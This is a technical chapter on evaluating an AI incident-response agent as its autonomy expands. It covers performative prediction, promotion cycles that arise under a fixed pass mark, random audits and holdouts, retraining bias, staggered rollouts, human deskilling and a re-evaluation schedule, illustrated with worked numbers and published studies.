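Audits and replays measure an agent over one period, but companies expand an agent's role in steps and evaluate it again before each step. Each expansion changes which incidents humans handle, and therefore the data for the next evaluation. If a company uses a simple pass mark, this feedback can lead it to repeatedly promote and demote an agent that hasn't changed.

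### The distribution map and performative risk

Most machine learning assumes that deploying a model doesn't affect the data it will meet. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop that assumption. One of their examples is a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because a model predicts default, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows from deploying a model with parameters θ, and call D the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that follow from its own deployment:

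PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the model's error on that case.

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, each judged on the data its own deployment would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to check. Checking stability takes one round of retraining, while checking optimality requires knowing what data every alternative model would have produced.

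Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% makes the true chance 74%. Retraining gives a forecast of 74%, which makes the true chance 74.8%, and repeated retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast is exactly right. A forecast of 83.3% makes the true chance only 76.7%, yet it has a smaller average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Since a model can lower its performative risk this way, a low performative risk is not always what people want.

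Retraining is sure to converge to a stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how sharply the slope of the error function changes with the data and the model, and γ how strongly that function curves. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by this factor or less. In the coin example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 and then 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small and the error function is well behaved.

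Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In their simplest counterexample, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

### An unchanged agent that passes and fails

A pass mark can produce the same pattern. Suppose the company in the worked example lets the agent act alone whenever it scores at least 80% on the previous month's gold set.

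| Month | Incidents the agent handles | Gold set | Agent's score | Decision for next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 84.5% | Grant autonomy |
| 2 | 590 | 410 | 72.0% | Withdraw it |
| 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 84.5% | Grant autonomy |
| 4 | 590 | 410 | 72.0% | Withdraw it |

The company deploys the agent at a chosen level of autonomy, and the gold set is the data that follow. Neither level is stable, because the score that follows from each leads the company to switch to the other. If humans are right on 79.5% of both routine and novel incidents, the company gets 876 incidents right in a month with autonomy and 795 in a month without it, so each month without autonomy results in 81 more wrong mitigations.

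Scoring the agent relative to humans doesn't help. The agent leads humans by 5 points on all 1,000 incidents but trails them by 7.5 points on the 410 that humans keep.

A longer window slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If the gold set covers the last six months, the score after the takeover falls to 83.5%, 82.4%, 80.9% and then 78.8%, as if the agent were slowly getting worse. The company withdraws autonomy after four months and restores it three months later, and the cycle repeats every seven months.

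Smaller steps end the cycle but leave the agent with the wrong number of incidents. If the company hands over a few more incidents each month, in the same proportions, and stops when the score reaches 80%, the agent ends up with about 340.

| Arrangement | Incidents the agent handles | Agent's gold-set score | Incidents the company gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans handle everything | 0 | 84.5% | 79.5% |
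| Expansion stops at the pass mark | 340 | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Takeover in the worked example | 590 | 72.0% | 87.6% |
| Agent handles every routine incident and no novel ones | 700 | 60.0% | 90.4% |

The second row is stable but far from optimal. In this example, the agent's score falls as the company gets better at dividing the work, because good routing leaves humans with the incidents on which the agent is weakest.

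### Repairs that end the cycle

Whether a repair works depends on how the router selected the incidents. The last column shows the variant where the agent keeps the routine incidents it classifies with high confidence.

| Repair | Score if routing is random within each category | Score if the agent keeps what it is sure of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 66.8% |
| Weight by category | 84.5% | 74.0% |
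| Audit a random sample of the agent's incidents | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Leave a random share to humans and weight by the logged probabilities | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Weighting by category alone still leaves the agent below the pass mark in the last column, so the cycle continues. The two repairs that rely on random selection end the cycle in both cases.

A company could also keep scoring the agent on the gold set from before the takeover. The agent would pass every month, even if the live system changed so much that its old answers no longer worked. Lowering the pass mark to 70% would stop this cycle but would also let in new agents that are less accurate than the company's engineers. The lower mark would stop working anyway once the agent took over all the routine incidents and its score dropped to 60%.

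Chance can still push a score across the 80% mark. If an agent is truly right on 81% of incidents and the margin of error is 2.7 points, it will score below 80% in nearly a quarter of months. The company can avoid most of these reversals by granting more autonomy only when the whole confidence interval is above the mark and withdrawing it only when the whole interval is below. The audit of 59 incidents gave an interval of 79.5% to 86.2%, so the agent would keep the autonomy it has but gain no more until the company audited more incidents.

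### Models retrained on their own effects

Real agents change, and evaluation influences how. In one example from Papapanagiotou and colleagues, AI Operator misdiagnosed an incident, and Google's automated judge then filed a bug with a plan for improving the agent. An agent can also learn from outcomes that it or an earlier version has altered.

Medical risk scores have the same problem, as explained in the discussion of holdouts. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) examine what happens if researchers keep retraining a score on patients whose doctors acted on the previous version.

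In the model, a higher score always prompts a stronger intervention, and each new score fits the latest period's data perfectly. A hypothetical alert type illustrates the two possible results. Without precautions, 60% of its alerts would lead to an outage. Engineers take more precautions when the score is higher, and the columns differ in how well those precautions work.

| Version of the score | Each 10 points of score cut the risk by 5 | Each 10 points of score cut the risk by 10 |
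|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 0% |
| Third | 45% | 60% |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 0% |
| Long run | Settles at 40% | Alternates between 60% and 0% |

In the right-hand column, engineers ignore the alert every other period, and outages return when they do. The left-hand column settles at 40%, but that is the risk after engineers have responded to a score of 40%. Anyone who reads it as the risk of doing nothing will underestimate that risk by 20 points.

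Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which a better fitting method leads to worse measured performance, so people might reject an update that is actually an improvement. They suggest three remedies: modeling the interventions explicitly, keeping a holdout group, and controlling the interventions.

Vaid and colleagues simulated such updates with 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results.

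| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Doctors use a model that predicts death, and researchers retrain it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Doctors use a kidney model, and researchers then build a model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Doctors use both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. The losses come from simulated changes in care, so real losses could be larger or smaller. The second and third scenarios matter for companies that run several agents. If one agent reverts bad releases before they cause trouble, an incident agent trained afterward will have few examples of failures caused by releases and may learn to look for other causes.

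In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions affected. An incident log should similarly list every agent that acted or advised on an incident, with its version. The researchers also recommend simulating each model's updating strategy at each site before using it there. A company can do this for a promotion rule with little effort by applying the rule to an imaginary agent with fixed accuracy. If the rule keeps granting and withdrawing autonomy, the company should fix it before applying it to real agents.

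### Separating the agent's effects from outside change

Some changes would have happened even without the agent, as companies launch products, traffic varies with the season, and AI tools write more of the code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one such change at Google. When dozens of code changes go live in quick succession, rolling back to the last good version can also remove important fixes made since. Rolling back may therefore no longer be the right response in cases where it was last year.

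Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish a covariate shift, which changes the mix of cases, from a concept shift, which changes how the features of a case relate to its outcome. Handing routine incidents to the agent changes the mix of cases in the gold set, but the agent is still right on 95% of routine incidents, so weighting can correct the score. When rollbacks become riskier, the right answer to the same alert changes. Weighting old labels can't correct for that, so experts have to label recent incidents.

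Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both sources of change in one formula. In period t, the data are a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) × D(θ) + αₜ × Pₜ

D(θ) is the part that responds to the deployed model, Pₜ is the part that changes on its own, and αₜ is the share that comes from Pₜ. The factor that decides whether retraining settles is now multiplied by 1 − αₜ. If it was 1.2, which is too high to guarantee convergence, an αₜ of 25% lowers it to 0.9. But the stable model now moves as Pₜ moves. In the paper's simulation of loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a credit model, a larger αₜ helped retraining when Pₜ stayed fixed and hurt it when Pₜ jumped at random. Frequent updates therefore suit a company whose systems change slowly, but they can leave an agent permanently out of date if the systems change abruptly.

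A company can use a staggered rollout to find out which part caused a particular drop, which it can't learn from the formula. It lists the services where it plans to expand the agent's role, randomizes their order, and compares those that have had the expansion with those still waiting. Suppose random audits give the following accuracy for the agent.

| Services | Before March | After March | Change |
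|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion in March | 84.5% | 79.5% | −5 points |
| Expansion in June | 84.5% | 81.5% | −3 points |

effect of expansion = change in the March group − change in the June group = −2 points

Three points of the five-point drop would have occurred without the expansion. The other two might come from restarts that clear alerts while a slow memory leak grows into an incident that is harder to fix. A manager who looked only at the March group would blame the expansion for the whole drop.

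This estimate needs a lot of data. If each of the four accuracy figures has a margin of error of 2.7 points, the margin for the effect is twice that, or 5.4 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about seven times as many audits. The estimate also assumes that the March expansion doesn't affect the waiting services, which is doubtful if the same engineers cover both groups and now have more time.

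Lee and Zrnic analyze a related method that deploys two slightly different models at once, one to each half of the population, and then moves toward the better one. A company could let the agent escalate below 70% confidence in half of the incidents and below 80% in the other half. Both halves face the same outside changes that month, so those changes cancel out of the comparison.

However, comparing two versions of an agent doesn't show what would happen with no agent. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework always has some model in use, so it can't define the effect of deploying a model compared with using none. Once a staggered rollout reaches the last service, the company can no longer compare services with and without the agent, unless it keeps a random holdout.

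### A human baseline that moves

The pass-and-fail cycle assumed that engineers return to 79.5% whenever the company withdraws the agent's autonomy. Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. This assumption may not hold for people who have spent months relying on an agent.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined at random whether the AI was on. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

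| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). In the later period, AI appeared to raise detection by about 3 points, but doctors using it still found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it was introduced. Neither of these smaller differences is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have found some of the benefit of such tools because doctors' detection without AI had worsened.

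The fall in detection has other possible explanations, because nobody randomized the before-and-after comparison. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers filled the free capacity with patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests the heavier workload could be responsible. Detection also fell most at the centers that had started highest, as would happen if their high early rates were partly luck. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill, so reduced attention seems a more likely cause than forgotten technique.

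Even so, a company should expect its engineers' baseline accuracy to change. If it fell from 79.5% to 74.5%, a holdout would show the agent's lead growing from 5 points to 10, although the agent was no better. The larger figure would overstate what the company gained by adopting the agent. The evaluator should therefore report both accuracies as well as the gap. Before deployment, the evaluator should also have engineers repair a fixed set of simulated faults. Similar engineers who haven't seen those faults can then attempt them every six months.

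### Engineers who don't want to work without AI

A holdout also needs people willing to work unaided. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had trouble meeting this requirement when it repeated an experiment on programmers (METR, 2026). In the first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In August 2025, METR began a similar experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

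This time, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the study were those with the most to gain from AI, and it calls the data very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

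On-call engineers have less chance to choose their tasks, since a fault triggers the page. But they can ask managers to exempt certain incidents from random assignment, or hand held-out incidents back to the agent. Exempting incidents does the same damage as METR's developers holding back tasks, because the exempted incidents never enter the experiment. Handing incidents back does less harm if the evaluator analyzes each incident by its original assignment, but like any override, it makes real differences harder to detect.

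The company should therefore track both rates. If they climb, it can try the remedies METR is considering, such as shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, or fixed tasks. METR is also considering assigning each person to do all their tasks either with or without AI. People would then find it harder to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them may refuse to join, and the experiment would be less sensitive. A refusal doesn't prove that the agent is better, since METR's earlier experiment found that developers' own estimates of their speedup could be quite unreliable.

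### Whether to preserve manual skills

Google's engineers consider it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially, because engineering organizations are aiming for up to four times as many code changes and people can't review and repair that volume by hand.

*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026), by a former LinkedIn reliability engineer, argues that responders safely learn how a system fails by handling routine incidents. When agents handle those incidents, people are left with the ones automation couldn't solve. Kalache expects average time to mitigation to fall while complex incidents take much longer. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that operators of automated systems need more training than before. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a talk by a reliability engineer at Anthropic,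 also covers how to use AI in on-call work without eroding human expertise.

In the worked example, each of the 20 engineers handles 35 routine and 15 novel incidents a month before the takeover, and 7 routine and 13.5 novel ones after it. Practice with novel incidents hardly changes, so the takeover is dangerous mainly if people need routine incidents to learn to handle novel ones, as Kalache believes. If the agent later takes everything except a 5% holdout, each engineer handles only 2.5 incidents a month and gets little practice with either kind.

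Google's safeguards also depend on manual skill. At L3, people still direct the response to novel failures. After someone presses the "Red Button", engineers have to take over while the system is in its worst state, possibly after months with little practice. They need to keep practicing how to diagnose unfamiliar failures, at least until agents can do it reliably, though Google is probably right that nobody needs to rehearse typing the commands for a traffic drain.

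Airlines use simulators to deal with the same problem. US airline captains have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, which includes emergencies that most will never face in flight. Kalache recommends simulated outages for on-call engineers too, though Kalache's employer, Rootly, has partnered with a company on such simulations. A company could test whether this practice helps by giving it monthly to a random half of its engineers, then comparing the two halves on new simulated faults. Tracking how long engineers take to resolve real complex incidents would be less informative, because the incidents that still reach people get harder as the agents improve.

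### What to re-estimate at each expansion

A company should approve each expansion of the agent's role for particular incident types and write down beforehand what would lead it to reverse that decision. The schedule below uses the same measurements each time so that the results are comparable.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before the expansion | The agent's accuracy on each affected type, engineers' accuracy on the fixed simulated faults, and how the promotion rule treats an imaginary agent that never changes |
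| At the expansion | The random order of services, the routing probabilities and the agent's version |
| Every month afterward | Accuracy from random audits, new human labels per type, and the rates of exemptions and handed-back incidents |
| Before the next expansion | The difference between expanded and waiting services, the gap between agent and humans in the holdout, and engineers' accuracy on the simulated faults |

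The length of each step should depend on how quickly labels arrive. An incident type that occurs ten times a month takes about seven months to supply the 73 labels calculated earlier, even if experts label every incident. A quarterly promotion schedule would be too fast for that type, although the company could pool it with similar types.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its permissions or makes an outage much worse | Suspend its autonomy on that type immediately |
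| The whole interval for its audited accuracy is below the pass mark | Withdraw autonomy on the affected types, whatever the cause |
| Humans clearly do better in the holdout on one type | Return that type to humans |
| Accuracy falls equally in expanded and waiting services, but stays above the mark | Look for an outside cause and update the agent |
| A type has no recent human labels, or engineers do worse on simulated faults | Pause further expansion and add audits, holdouts or practice |
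| Only the unweighted gold-set score falls | Change nothing |

The third and last rows can apply at the same time. In the worked example, humans are right more often than the agent on novel incidents, so the company should give humans back the 30 novel incidents that the agent handles. The company would then get about six more incidents right each month, but the agent's unweighted score would fall from 72.0% to 71.1%.

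After the company withdraws the agent's autonomy, the gold set fills up with routine incidents again, so the unweighted score recovers even if the agent hasn't improved. The company should restore autonomy only if a changed agent passes the evaluation on the incident types that caused the withdrawal, or if further audits show that the original finding was wrong.
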